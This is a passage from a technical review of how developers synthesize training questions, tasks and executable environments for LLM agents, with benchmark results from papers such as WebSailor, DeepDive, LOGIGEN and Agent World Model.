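Finally, developers test the questions on existing models. Lu and colleagues discard any question that GPT-4o with basic search solves at least once in four attempts. This removes easy questions but can keep broken ones, since a model also fails when the reference answer is wrong. *SearchArt* addresses this by filtering in three stages. First, a baseline model without tools must fail every attempt, which removes questions it can answer from memory. Second, the same model tries with search tools, and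 the team favours questions it solves no more than half the time. Third, a stronger agent attempts these questions, and the team discards any it never solves.

### Measuring difficulty

The table combines measurements from *WebSailor* and *WebExplorer*. WebDancer is an earlier set of training questions, and all the models had search tools.

| Questions | Average turns, Claude 4 Sonnet | Correct, Claude 4 Sonnet | Correct, o4-mini | Correct, DeepSeek-R1 |
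|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebDancer | 5.4 | 62.0% | 90.2% | 84.4% |
| WebSailor | 8.2 | 35.0% | 47.3% | 38.9% |
| WebExplorer, before blurring | 7.9 | 86.6% | – | – |
| WebExplorer, after blurring | 9.9 | 67.1% | – | – |
| BrowseComp | – | 12.2% | 26.3% | 9.5% |

Blurring the clues lowered Claude's accuracy by about 20 points and added two turns on average. Among correct attempts at the WebDancer questions, more than half took two tool calls and almost none took more than ten, whereas many correct attempts at the WebSailor questions took more than five and some took more than twenty.

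Turns and accuracy measure different things. WebSailor's questions took Claude fewer turns than WebExplorer's blurred ones, but Claude answered only about half as many correctly. *WebSailor* acknowledges that some of its questions have more than one valid answer, which may be part of the reason. An agent that searches well but finds a valid answer other than the expected one gets no reward. Low accuracy on a training set can therefore come from flawed questions as well as hard ones.

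### Do harder questions train better agents?

*DeepDive* provides the most useful comparison. It takes a 32-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate recorded searches and trains it further by reinforcement learning, either on HotpotQA or on the paper's own hard synthetic questions. In both cases, the questions have short reference answers and the model searches the web.

| Test | After HotpotQA | After hard questions |
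|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, sample of 266 | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| BrowseComp-ZH, in Chinese | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Xbench-DeepSearch | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| SEAL-0 | 21.6% | 25.5% |

The BrowseComp gap is only seven or eight questions, but training on the hard set gave better results on all four tests, with slightly more tool calls on each. This is fairly good evidence that the older datasets were weak because their questions were easy, not because they used the question-answer format.

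Both agents also learned from examples before reinforcement learning began. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 858 successful searches by Claude, and *WebSailor* used just over 2,000 examples for the same purpose. Without this stage, reinforcement learning still improved WebSailor's model, but it ended well behind the fine-tuned version, especially on BrowseComp. On questions this hard, an untrained agent almost never earns a reward to learn from. Once a model has the basic habits, reinforcement learning can improve it a lot. Liu and colleagues used it to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's BrowseComp score from 7.9% to 15.7%, without worked solutions during that stage.

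Harder is not always better. The developers of *WebSailor-V2* tried training directly on BrowseComp's test questions and got substantially poorer results than with their synthetic ones, though they give no figures. They suggest that the human-written questions are too noisy and too few for a model to learn a consistent pattern. Excessive difficulty is another possible explanation, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If R1 had a 9.5% chance on every question, as it averaged on BrowseComp, 55% of groups of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure. At the 38.9% it averaged on WebSailor's questions, 98% would. (Real questions vary in difficulty, which lowers both shares.)

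A result in *DeepDive* makes noise in human-written questions a less convincing explanation. Annotators working with OpenAI's o3 wrote about 3,300 questions in the style of BrowseComp. A model trained on a filtered subset scored 22.2% on BrowseComp, compared with 15.3% for a model trained on the graph-made questions, although it did slightly worse on SEAL-0. Human involvement can evidently help when there are enough questions and someone removes the ambiguous ones and those with wrong answers.

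In 2025, GPT-4o with browsing scored 1.9% on BrowseComp and OpenAI's Deep Research scored 51.5%. The best score among open agents trained on synthetic questions rose from 12.0% in July (WebSailor) to 35.3% in September (WebSailor-V2). Zhao and colleagues reported that by May 2026 the strongest models had passed 90% and the test no longer separated them well. On their own LoHoSearch questions, the best model they tried, GPT-5.5, scored 34.7%.

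Synthetic questions still seem to help a model that is already good at searching. *SearchArt*, a Huawei paper from July 2026, reports that a 27-billion-parameter model improved from 61.0% to 70.1% on BrowseComp after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together. The nine-point gain is approximate because the starting score is the published one rather than Huawei's own measurement.

### More searching is not better searching

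A rising number of tool calls isn't always a sign of progress, though developers often present it as one. During *WebExplorer*'s reinforcement learning, the average number of calls rose from about 11 to over 16 while the BrowseComp score doubled. Some of that increase was probably necessary, because an agent that gives up after two searches can't answer these questions. But training on hard questions also left DeepDive's model with a tendency to "over-search", as Lu and colleagues call it, and its long searches were often the ones in which it was lost. When Lu and colleagues sampled eight answers per question and kept the one with the fewest tool calls, accuracy on their BrowseComp sample rose from 12.0% to 24.8%, compared with 18.8% from taking the most common answer.

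In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (August 2026), Liu and Zhu ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with 830 questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People have marked which documents support each answer. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, got 74.1% of the questions right with a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, got 38.0% right with a median of 33. Across the six agents, accuracy correlated strongly with the share of supporting documents an agent found (0.99) but only weakly with how much text it read (0.16).

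Six agents are too few to put much weight on the correlations, so Liu and Zhu also compared agents on the same question. On 366 questions, some agents found a document sufficient for the answer and others did not. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. Unsuccessful attempts were about two to three times as long as successful ones, but agents found most of the useful evidence early in both. A smaller test on the open web showed a similar pattern. These results don't mean that cutting searches would raise accuracy, since, as Liu and Zhu point out, an agent may search for a long time because it is failing.

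Developers have tried to discourage waste through the reward. *DeepDive* subtracts a small penalty when queries within an attempt share many words. This cut tool calls by roughly 14% without hurting accuracy. *SearchArt* adds a bonus that is highest between 20 and 70 turns out of 100 and becomes a penalty above 80. It also penalizes attempts under 10 turns, so a correct five-turn answer loses reward. Penalizing short attempts may be reasonable for its training questions, whose recorded searches take at least 20 turns, but it would be a bad rule for ordinary questions.

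### Searching for what the model already knows

An agent can also do well on these questions by guessing first and then searching for confirmation. When *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six recent models without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When agents did search, more than half of their queries came from names or ideas that first appeared in their own reasoning, not in anything they had retrieved.

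The researchers then left the search tool in place but removed every document that supported the answer. Average success fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models without tools. They read this as a failure because they think a good agent should keep a plausible answer when its search turns up nothing. That seems too harsh, since an agent that drops a guess it can't support may be behaving sensibly, even though it loses points on this test. Still, the result shows that the agents' searches led them away from answers they could otherwise have given.

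Their new test has 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the preceding 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Human searchers solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, so the new questions are probably not much harder.

This complicates Liu and Zhu's finding too. An agent that guesses the right name will write a better query and find the right document sooner, so apparent search skill may partly be prior knowledge, as Liu and Zhu acknowledge. This is a problem for training because an outcome reward is the same whether the agent discovers an answer or confirms one it remembered. Rare seed entities and a test without tools reduce the problem, but only relative to what the testing model can recall. A newer model may be able to answer the same questions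 without searching, so a fixed list of search questions can lose its value as training data even if every answer remains correct.

### What a read-only web leaves out

A question can require two searches or fifty, and training on harder questions produces agents that search more effectively, so the answer format itself does not stop question-answer data from training agents. But the evidence for this comes from tests of search and research. The closest thing to a test of wider transfer is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, on which *WebExplorer*'s model went from 16.0% to 17.3% during reinforcement learning.

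Searching also doesn't change the pages, which makes training easier because all the attempts in a group can share the same web or a stored copy of it. *WebSailor-V2* used an offline copy of Wikipedia for its early experiments, and *SearchArt* reuses saved search results. But a search agent gets no practice at avoiding or repairing mistakes that change state, such as booking the wrong flight.

A search agent also doesn't have to find out what someone wants. BrowseComp's questions are obscure, but their clues are meant to determine one answer, so nobody needs to add anything. By contrast, an agent could not discover the airline customer's 11 o'clock limit by searching. *SearchArt* moves some way towards real requests by collecting questions from users of a live search service and generating more in the same style. One question is whether to replace two 27-inch monitors with a single 32-inch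 one for programming, spreadsheets and occasional games. A good adviser might ask how wide the desk is, but SearchArt's agent only has tools for searching, reading pages and checking its evidence, and none for asking the user a question.

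## Making tasks longer and more complex

A search question gets harder mainly when its answer is harder to find. Tasks in which an agent changes something can be hard in more ways, and people who write about agents tend to call all of them "complexity". The table shows the flight-booking task with each kind of difficulty added.

| Kind of difficulty | The flight booking with this added |
|---|---|
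| More steps | The customer wants to move six reservations, all in the same way |
| Dependencies between steps | The agent can't quote a price difference until it has read the reservation and found the new flight |
| Branches that depend on state | The afternoon flight may be full, and then the agent should offer a different one |
| Hidden constraints | The ticket turns out to be basic economy, which the customer didn't mention |
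| Variety of tools | The reservation number is in an email and the date of her meeting is in a calendar |

Length and complexity don't always go together. Moving six reservations in the same way takes many turns but only one plan. A five-turn conversation can be hard if the customer has a basic economy ticket, because the agent has to refuse the request.

*LiveClawBench* (Long, Du et al., 2026) tested 17 models as personal assistants on 134 tasks, using 22 simulated online services. It labelled each task with the difficulties it contains, such as needing several services, starting from a corrupted state, or leaving part of the goal unstated. The five best models averaged 83 out of 100 on tasks with none of these difficulties and 62 on tasks with two. The average for the six weakest models fell from 61 to 43.

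The figures show that difficulties accumulate, but not that two together lower scores by more than the sum of their separate effects, although Long and colleagues describe them as compounding. Tasks that needed several services scored 11.6 points lower on average, and tasks with a partly unstated goal scored 17.4 points lower, so a loss of about 20 points for two difficulties is no more than addition would predict. The tasks being compared may also differ in other ways.

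Among the best models, the labels accounted for 18.6% of the variation in scores between tasks, compared with 9.6% for subject area. Among the weakest models, subject area mattered slightly more than the labels. Developers could therefore build a training set that covers ten industries but contains only one kind of difficulty.

### Sampling from a graph of tools

A random list of tool calls rarely makes a sensible task, because many calls need information that only an earlier call can supply. *ToolVerse* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds a graph of the tools in each environment. An arrow runs from one tool to another if the second needs the first one's output, or only makes sense after it. A language model proposes the arrows, and a program removes any loops.

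The sampling procedure counts each tool's unmet prerequisites and puts the tools with none into a pool. It draws up to $N$ tools from the pool to form a stage, then lowers the count of every tool that depended on them. Tools whose count reaches zero join the pool. The procedure keeps forming stages this way until the pool is empty.

Suppose an airline has six tools, the customer has already named her route, and $N = 2$. The table shows the number of unmet prerequisites at each point.

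| Tool | Needs | At the start | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up customer | – | 0 | used | used | used |
| Search flights | – | 0 | used | used | used |
| Read reservation | Look up customer | 1 | 0 | used | used |
| List saved cards | Look up customer | 1 | 0 | used | used |
| Quote price difference | Read reservation, search flights | 2 | 1 | 0 | used |
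| Change flight | Quote price difference, list saved cards | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Stage 1 looks up the customer and searches for flights, stage 2 reads the reservation and lists her cards, stage 3 gets the quote, and stage 4 changes the flight. If the program drew one tool at a time instead, it could produce 11 different orders. A random order of the six tools would follow the arrows only about 1.5% of the time (11 of 720).

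The program then fills in the details. For instance, it copies the reservation number from the customer lookup and takes other values from the database. A language model turns the completed calls into a conversation in which a user makes several requests. Zhou and colleagues replay the calls to check that they work, and drop any task that a teacher model fails in all eight attempts. This left 2,987 conversations, averaging 3.8 requests each.

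This method produces long tasks with real dependencies, but the tasks have no branches, since the program fixes the correct calls before it writes the request. The reward also requires those particular calls with the right arguments, so an agent that completes the request in another valid way gets no reward for that turn.

After ordinary GRPO on these tasks, Qwen3-8B rose from 28.9% to 35.3% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and from 27.9% to 30.1% on τ²-bench. When the researchers scored each turn separately, it reached 37.5% and 32.4%. A second model, Qwen2.5-14B, improved with ordinary GRPO by 12 points on BFCL's basic tasks but by no more than 2.5 points on those with a missing tool, a missing detail or a very long context. That model seems to have learned to carry out a sequence of calls more than to notice that something was missing, although Qwen3-8B improved on missing details too. Neither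 result isolates the effect of the graph. That would require a comparison with tasks sampled some other way.

### Growing a path into a tree

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Qwen*, start with similar straight paths, such as searching for a flight, booking it and confirming. After each round of reinforcement learning, a larger model uses the agent's attempts to generate other ways each situation could have gone, so the path grows into a tree over several rounds. For example, the flight might be sold out, and the agent could then look for a train or try a nearby airport.

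The next step turns the tree of possibilities into tasks by picking a branch and working backwards to the circumstances that would make it correct. This is necessary because an agent that always finds a seat never needs the other branches. The train branch is correct, for example, when the database has no seats left and the user has to reach Beijing tonight. The agent also receives written instructions, which get longer as the tree grows.

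The simulated user may also push the agent towards the wrong branch. In one published task, a basketball coach asks an agent to nominate a player for an all-state team and to add the player's captaincy to his profile. The rules require a grade average of at least 3.0 and no disciplinary hold. The coach says the academic office has confirmed the player's eligibility, but the school's records show an average of 2.8 and an active hold. The task takes only a few calls, but to pass, the agent must check the coach's claim, update the profile and never submit the nomination.

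Lyu and colleagues keep a task only if a strong model can solve it by following the intended branch. They trained models on about 100,000 examples, some of which were mathematics and search questions. Across the three domains of τ²-bench and four groups of BFCL tasks, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 23.8% to 47.4%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's rose from 36.2% to 50.2%.

Both models improved over three further rounds of training, but their gains shrank as they approached Qwen3-235B's score of 52.0%. Qwen3-235B wrote the tasks, simulated the users and tools, and graded the attempts. This may limit the method, since the model must be able to solve the tasks it supplies and so can't supply any beyond its own ability. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one family of models may introduce bias. The agents' scores on outside tests are some evidence that they learned more than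 how to satisfy one grader's criteria. But each round added both harder tasks and more training, so it is unclear how much the branches contributed.

### Starting from the rules

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) object in *LOGIGEN* to building tasks backwards from a successful series of tool calls. Such tasks rarely include a refused payment or a full flight, so the agent gets little practice at changing its plan. This criticism is fair to sampling from a tool graph, but less fair to the branching method, which deliberately adds obstacles.

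Their own method begins with written rules. In a portal for business travel, for example, a flight over $1,000 needs a manager's approval, and only directors and above may book business class. A language model turns the rules into database triggers, which are code that runs whenever someone tries to write to the database. Unlike the τ-bench airline's writing tool, this database rejects a forbidden change and returns an error message with a hint.

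A second model sets up a starting state close to a limit. If the rules allow $N$ bookings, the database might begin with $N - 1$, so that one more succeeds and the next one fails. Two more models then explore the environment together, one playing a client with a goal and the other a consultant who knows the rules and uses the tools. When the database rejects an action, they look for an alternative. The database's final state becomes the target, and an agent in training succeeds if it reaches the same state by any route, apart from differences in details such as timestamps.

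If the database enforces the rules, an agent could learn to try actions and wait for an error, which would be a bad habit in a system with weaker safeguards. Zeng and colleagues give the agent the written rules and penalize rejected writes during reinforcement learning, which should discourage this.

They made about 20,000 tasks. In a published breakdown of 10,000, only 51 required little more than following direct commands. Qwen3-32B solved 40.7% of τ²-bench tasks at first, 62.7% after imitating about 3,000 successful trajectories, and 79.5% after reinforcement learning. But imitating 20,000 trajectories without reinforcement learning got it to 77.5%. The 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher with imitation alone (72.1%) than with reinforcement learning (71.8%). Much of the benefit therefore came from good tasks and good demonstrations. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which scores 80.4%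 on the same test, supplied the demonstrations.

All three groups trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on τ²-bench. The table gives the average over its three domains.

| How developers made the tasks | Before | After | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from a tool graph | 27.9% | 32.4% | Reinforcement learning on 2,987 conversations, with separate credit for each turn |
| Growing a path into a tree | 18.0% | 51.4% | Several rounds of reinforcement learning on about 100,000 examples, including mathematics and search |
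| Starting from written rules | 30.8% | 71.8% | Imitation of about 3,000 trajectories, then reinforcement learning |

These results don't reliably rank the methods, because the amount and type of training differ too much. The starting scores differ partly because Lyu and colleagues tested the model without extended reasoning. Zeng and colleagues also trained on travel booking, shopping support and telecom support, which are close to the test's airline, retail and telecom domains. Their result is good evidence that rule-based tasks prepare an agent for similar work, but weaker evidence that they prepare it for new kinds of work.

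### Requests no person would make

Making tasks this way can produce requests that nobody would write. A model that has to turn twelve tool calls into a message may just list them ("look up my account, then list my cards, then..."). The agent then practises following a list and no longer has to plan around the dependencies that the program built in.

Zhou and colleagues address this by prompting the model that writes the request to give a high-level goal and leave the steps implicit, as "book me a flight" implies checking availability. This conflicts somewhat with their reward, which requires particular calls. A sensible agent given a vague request may choose different calls and lose its reward, but specifying every call would turn the request into a list of calls again.

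This is less of a problem for the other two methods. In Lyu and colleagues' tasks, much of the difficulty comes from the environment, so the user can ask for something simple and the agent discovers the obstacle. Zeng and colleagues remove tool names, internal identifiers and procedures from the description, keeping only what the user wants and why. They check the final state, so the agent can choose its own steps. But the description must still determine every relevant change to the database, so even these users want unusually specific things.

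The best evidence that the tasks are natural enough to be useful is that agents trained on them improve on τ²-bench, a benchmark of human-written tasks. But τ²-bench has its own bias. Long and colleagues argue that benchmark developers tend to choose tasks that are easy to simulate and check, which leaves out much of what people ask of an assistant. Training tasks with the same bias could still raise τ²-bench scores.

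### Difficulty that fits the learner

A task can be realistic, complex and useless for training if the model always fails it, because GRPO then has nothing to compare. With eight attempts, each succeeding independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all eight succeed and that all eight fail. At $p = 0.5$ the result is about 99%, and at $p = 0.02$ it is about 15%. The formula is symmetrical, so a task the model solves 98% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 2% of the time.

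Lengthening tasks therefore helps only up to a point. The agent in the earlier calculation gets each step right 99% of the time and fails if it makes a single error. On an eight-step task it usually succeeds, so fewer than half of its groups are mixed. At 100 steps nearly every group is mixed, but at 400 steps the agent almost always fails and learns nothing from most groups.

In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) select tasks on this principle. They had their fine-tuned model attempt each task eight times and kept the tasks it solved between one and five times. They selected 3,200 of the 38,000 tasks for reinforcement learning. The last column below applies their rule to the same imaginary agent.

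| Steps in the task | Chance of success | Chance of a mixed group | Chance of passing the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 47% | 2% |
| 100 | 37% | 97% | 94% |
| 400 | 1.8% | 13% | 13% |

The filter discards tasks that the model solves six or seven times out of eight, even though these also produce mixed groups. This may be because the model improves during training and would soon solve such tasks every time. However, eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate. A task with a 1.8% chance of success can pass the filter because of one lucky attempt, and most of its groups in training will then contain only failures.

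The right difficulty also depends on the model. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on the same 30,000 problems with the same method. Qwen3-4B kept improving, but Qwen2.5-7B soon stalled. They then had Qwen2.5-7B attempt each problem eight times, removed those it always or never solved, and chose a mix of easy, medium and hard problems similar to the one Qwen3-4B had faced. Qwen2.5-7B improved much more with this selection. Tasks that suit one model can therefore be a poor choice for another, or for the same model a few hundred updates later.

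### Variety of tools and tasks

It was unclear whether skills learned from search training carry over to tasks where an agent must make changes, such as updating records. Tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that training on search alone can make a model worse at such tasks. WebExplorer's 8-billion-parameter search model scored 17.8% on MedAgentBench, where an agent reads and updates simulated patient records, compared with 38.4% for Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 7.0%, compared with 10.8% for Qwen3-8B.

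Chen and colleagues' training tasks are also questions with reference answers, but they use 373 working tools for general use, finance, biology, medicine and academic research. To make a task, the program picks a starting subject (such as the cancer drug erlotinib), 15 to 50 tools, and a few example questions. One model calls the tools and collects their results, and another writes a question whose answer follows from those results. The models repeat this process three times to make the question more complex. The question should be answerable with the tools provided because they have already returned the necessary facts, whereas a question written before the tools are called may have no answer.

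They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 48,000 successful trajectories and then ran reinforcement learning on the 3,200 selected tasks. On nine outside benchmarks, the average gain was 16.2 points after fine-tuning and 22.2 after both stages. In three of the benchmarks, the agent can change its environment.

| Test | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | 38.4% | 50.2% | 57.3% |
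| SWE-bench Verified | 10.8% | 13.2% | 18.3% |
| Toolathlon, with 604 tools | 0.9% | 4.7% | 8.3% |

This is some of the strongest evidence against the claim that question-answer data fails to train agents. The agent improved at tasks that required it to change something, even though none of its training tasks did. The gains on software repairs and Toolathlon were modest, and the model still had much to learn on both, but they show that narrow training data is a bigger problem than the question format.

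A further experiment supports this, although it used only fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues held the number of examples at 12,000 while widening the tools from one domain to four, and separately raised the number of search examples from 12,000 to 48,000. The wider tools helped more on outside tests, despite a quarter as much data. (How best to divide a budget between more tasks and other kinds of variety is a separate matter.)

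Variety may also help a model keep exploring. During reinforcement learning, a model tends to settle on a few ways of working, and its attempts become too similar for it to learn much from them. Researchers track this with *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Yu and colleagues compared training on a varied set of questions with training on a mathematics-only set. Entropy rose further with the varied set and stayed higher. The model trained on the varied set passed 50% on AIME 2025 within 150 training steps, while the model trained only on mathematics needed 220. The two sets may also have differed in difficulty, which could explain the result instead. Both sets consisted of questions with checkable answers, so here too a developer could gain from variety without building a stateful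 environment.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *HYBRID-GYM* that some kinds of variety in training tasks are more useful than others for programming agents. They wanted tasks that didn't require installing and running whole software projects, which takes a lot of work. In one task, the agent has to use a short description of a function to find it among thousands of others in a project, then write a comment there. The other tasks are locating the cause of a reported bug, finding everything that a function calls, and rewriting a function whose contents the researchers had removed.

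Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 4,470 successful trajectories, mostly from stronger models, raised its score from 7.0% to 32.4% on SWE-bench Verified, from 9.0% to 16.9% on a test of writing software tests, and from 8.3% to 13.5% on a test of building libraries. The training used no reinforcement learning, and none of the tasks required the agent to fix a bug. Training a smaller model on 500 examples of finding functions raised its SWE-bench score from 1.8% to 12.8%, compared with 10.6% for 491 bug-fixing examples from an earlier dataset.

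Other tasks transferred poorly to work on whole projects. Single-file programming problems helped little, even when Xie and colleagues put each problem inside a dummy project and gave the agent the same tools. Practice at replacing one given piece of text with another also helped little. The function-finding task lost most of its benefit when the agent only had to describe its plan in a message instead of writing it into a file. Useful practice seems to require finding the right place in a large project, making real decisions, and editing files the way the final job requires.

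Xie and colleagues found that training on the longest quarter of their successful trajectories produced a much better agent than training on the shortest quarter. But the longer trajectories also contained more actions to imitate and may have come from harder tasks, so this doesn't show that adding steps to a task makes it better training data.

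## Building many different environments

A developer can write thousands of tasks for one airline and still get an agent that has learned only how that airline's software behaves. An agent trained only in Zeng and colleagues' travel portal, for example, could rely on error messages that the τ-bench airline never sends. It could also pick up smaller habits, such as assuming that an empty search result means there are no flights, when elsewhere it means a misspelt airport code.

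Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, define an environment as an executable set of rules. The rules fix what the agent can do, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A new task changes the goal within those rules, whereas a new environment changes the rules. To compare two environments $E$ and $E'$, they look at how differently the two behave towards an agent:

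$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\bigl(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\bigr)$$

Here $z_{1:H}$ is the record of observations, actions and feedback over $H$ turns, $D$ is a distance between probability distributions, and the supremum is taken over all policies in the class $\Pi$. If the result is zero, every policy in the class produces the same distribution of records in both environments, so a second version with different code adds nothing to training. A positive result is less informative, because two shops with the same rules but different products also produce different observations.

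One training environment may be enough if only the facts will change later. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents in a fictional world, then tested them in a new world of the same size and in one ten times larger. Searching works the same way in all three worlds. The agents performed similarly in each, so they had learned to search rather than memorized the first world's facts.

*DeliveryGym* (2026) trained agents to plan delivery shifts in a simulator and varied the cities they trained on. Each run used 2,400 trajectories and the same number of updates. Training on eight cities instead of one raised the agents' income by 61%, and the step from four to eight contributed 14%. Widening the pool of tasks within one city from 200 to 144,000 raised income by 47%. Because the amount of training was constant, this is cleaner evidence that variety helps than most studies of software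 tools provide, although the cities differ in layout rather than in how the agent's tools work.

### Real services, imitated tools and generated code

Developers can create environments by connecting the agent to real services, having a language model imitate its tools, or generating programs that behave like the services.

Real services are the most faithful option, and developers often reach them through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting models to tools. But *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many services have no public interface. Training may also need to call a service thousands of times, and *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that network delays can destabilize reinforcement learning. Resetting is an even more basic problem,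 because a real airline will not supply 16 identical copies of a reservation for a group of attempts or undo a booking when an attempt ends.

A language model can imitate a tool from its description alone. It reads the agent's call and writes a plausible response, so a developer can set up a new environment in minutes. However, keeping the responses consistent is difficult without a database. If the agent moves a flight to 21 May, the imitating model still has to report 21 May eight turns later. Running such an environment is also expensive, since every tool call requires another call to a language model.

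Generated code is the third option. A language model writes the program once, and it then runs as ordinary software that reads and changes a database. The same call in the same state gives the same result, and a reset only requires a fresh copy of the database. However, the code contains bugs, and the world it simulates tends to be tidier than a real one.

Wang and colleagues compared environments run by code with environments in which GPT-5 simulated the tools' responses. Both versions used the same tasks and tools. The table gives the overall BFCL score and the percentage of τ²-bench tasks solved.

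| Qwen3 model | BFCL, untrained | BFCL, simulated tools | BFCL, coded tools | τ²-bench, untrained | τ²-bench, simulated tools | τ²-bench, coded tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 64.5 | 15.8 | 13.7 | 22.6 |
| 8B | 53.8 | 52.5 | 65.9 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| 14B | 61.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 | 36.7 | 31.4 | 39.0 |

Coded tools did better than simulated ones every time, which Wang and colleagues attribute to more consistent behaviour. Another result in their paper suggests that much of the advantage may come from better rewards, because a coded environment leaves a database that the verifier can inspect. When they trained in coded environments with a judge that saw only the agent's trajectory, the three models averaged 57.6 on BFCL and 24.4% on τ²-bench, slightly below the 58.6 and 25.5% they averaged after training in simulated environments.

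### Agent World Model, step by step

Agent World Model, the pipeline behind those coded environments, starts from the names of 100 popular websites and uses GPT-5 to write every part of 1,000 working applications. Suppose one of the applications is an airline's booking site.

The pipeline first generates scenarios by having the model propose new services in the style of the 100 examples. A classifier keeps services in which users create and change records, such as booking sites, and excludes others, such as news sites. A second filter removes near-duplicates, and limits on each category prevent online shops from dominating the collection.

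The model next writes ten tasks for each scenario, before any software exists. Wang and colleagues borrow this order from software engineering, where requirements come before design. Each task must be one that an agent can complete with tools alone, must assume the user has already logged in, and must contain every necessary detail. For example, "Move reservation 1042 to the 2 p.m. flight on 21 May" would qualify, but "get me there a day later" would not.

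The model then designs a database with the tables the tasks require, such as customers, flights and reservations. It fills the tables so that every task is possible at the start. In this example, reservation 1042 must exist and the afternoon flight must have a free seat. The average environment has 18.5 tables and 129 records.

The model next writes the tools in two stages, because one environment can need more than 3,000 lines of code and the model has difficulty writing that much without a plan. It first specifies each tool's inputs and outputs, then writes a Python program in which the tools read and change the database. An average environment has 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code.

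Finally, the model writes a check for each task. The check compares the database before and after an attempt and extracts the relevant changes. GPT-5 reads this evidence along with the trajectory and decides whether the agent completed the task, completed part of it, or failed, or whether the environment itself broke down. Completion earns 1, partial completion 0.1, and the other outcomes 0. (How checks of this kind go wrong is a subject in itself.)

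When generated code crashes, the pipeline sends the error message back to the model, which tries again up to five times. More than 85% of components ran at the first attempt. The whole process costs about $57 per 100 environments.

Environments that run without crashing can still have bugs. Wang and colleagues had two other models inspect 100 of the environments. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% of them and judged that bugs made 14% of tasks impossible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83% and judged 11.5% of tasks impossible because of them. In a manual inspection, 44% of the bugs involved unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, such as a missing value, and 14% involved operations that broke the database's own constraints.

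During reinforcement learning, only about 4% of attempts ran into an environment error. The two findings are compatible, since most bugs affect a few tools in rare circumstances. But the 4% includes only runtime errors. A tool that writes the wrong date without raising an error would not be counted, so bugs could affect a larger share of attempts.

Impossible tasks also make the collection look harder than it is. Each of the three Qwen3 models failed every attempt at 24% to 28% of the training tasks, which Wang and colleagues present as evidence of real difficulty. If their inspectors' estimates hold for these tasks, around half may be broken.

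Under GRPO, a broken task does no direct harm if every attempt earns zero. But partial completion earns 0.1, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a single 0.1 among 15 zeros gets an advantage of about +3.87, the same as a single 1 would get. An impossible task can therefore still push the model strongly towards whatever the judge scored as partial completion.

None of the environments asks the agent to refuse a request, find out a missing detail or respect limits on who may see which data. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCL's hallucination tests, where the right response is often to make no call, fell from 76.4% to 70.8% after training. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to their reward for correctly formatted calls. Adding more environments of the same kind would not fix it.

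### From ten environments to two thousand

Wang and colleagues trained on 526 of their 1,000 environments because their computing power was limited. They also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on smaller sets. Training on ten environments severely damaged its performance, probably through overfitting, while training on 100 improved it substantially and training on 526 improved it further. Each environment has at most ten tasks, so the ten-environment run also had at most 100 tasks, which could explain some of the damage.

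*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with a similar name, provides a longer curve. The team built 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools, taking themes from descriptions of real MCP servers, from tool documentation and from companies' product requirements. For each theme, an agent searched the web for real data, organized it into a database, and searched again to enlarge it. A coding agent then wrote the tools and their tests. The standard for tools was low: the team kept any that ran and passed more than half of their tests. They were stricter about tasks, keeping only those that an agent had solved consistently at least twice in five attempts.

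The researchers tested the effect of training on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments, using four groups of tasks: database work in MCPMark, web search and multi-turn tool use in BFCL, and the airline domain of τ²-bench. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all 1,978. It rose most from 10 to 100 environments and from 100 to 500. Later gains were smaller each time, even though the last two steps added almost 1,500 environments.

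Database work improved from 4.8% to 19.9% and web search from 7.0% to 47.0%. Web search accounts for about half of the average gain, and it is the skill that agents already learn well from question-answer data. Multi-turn tool use and airline tasks improved more gradually.

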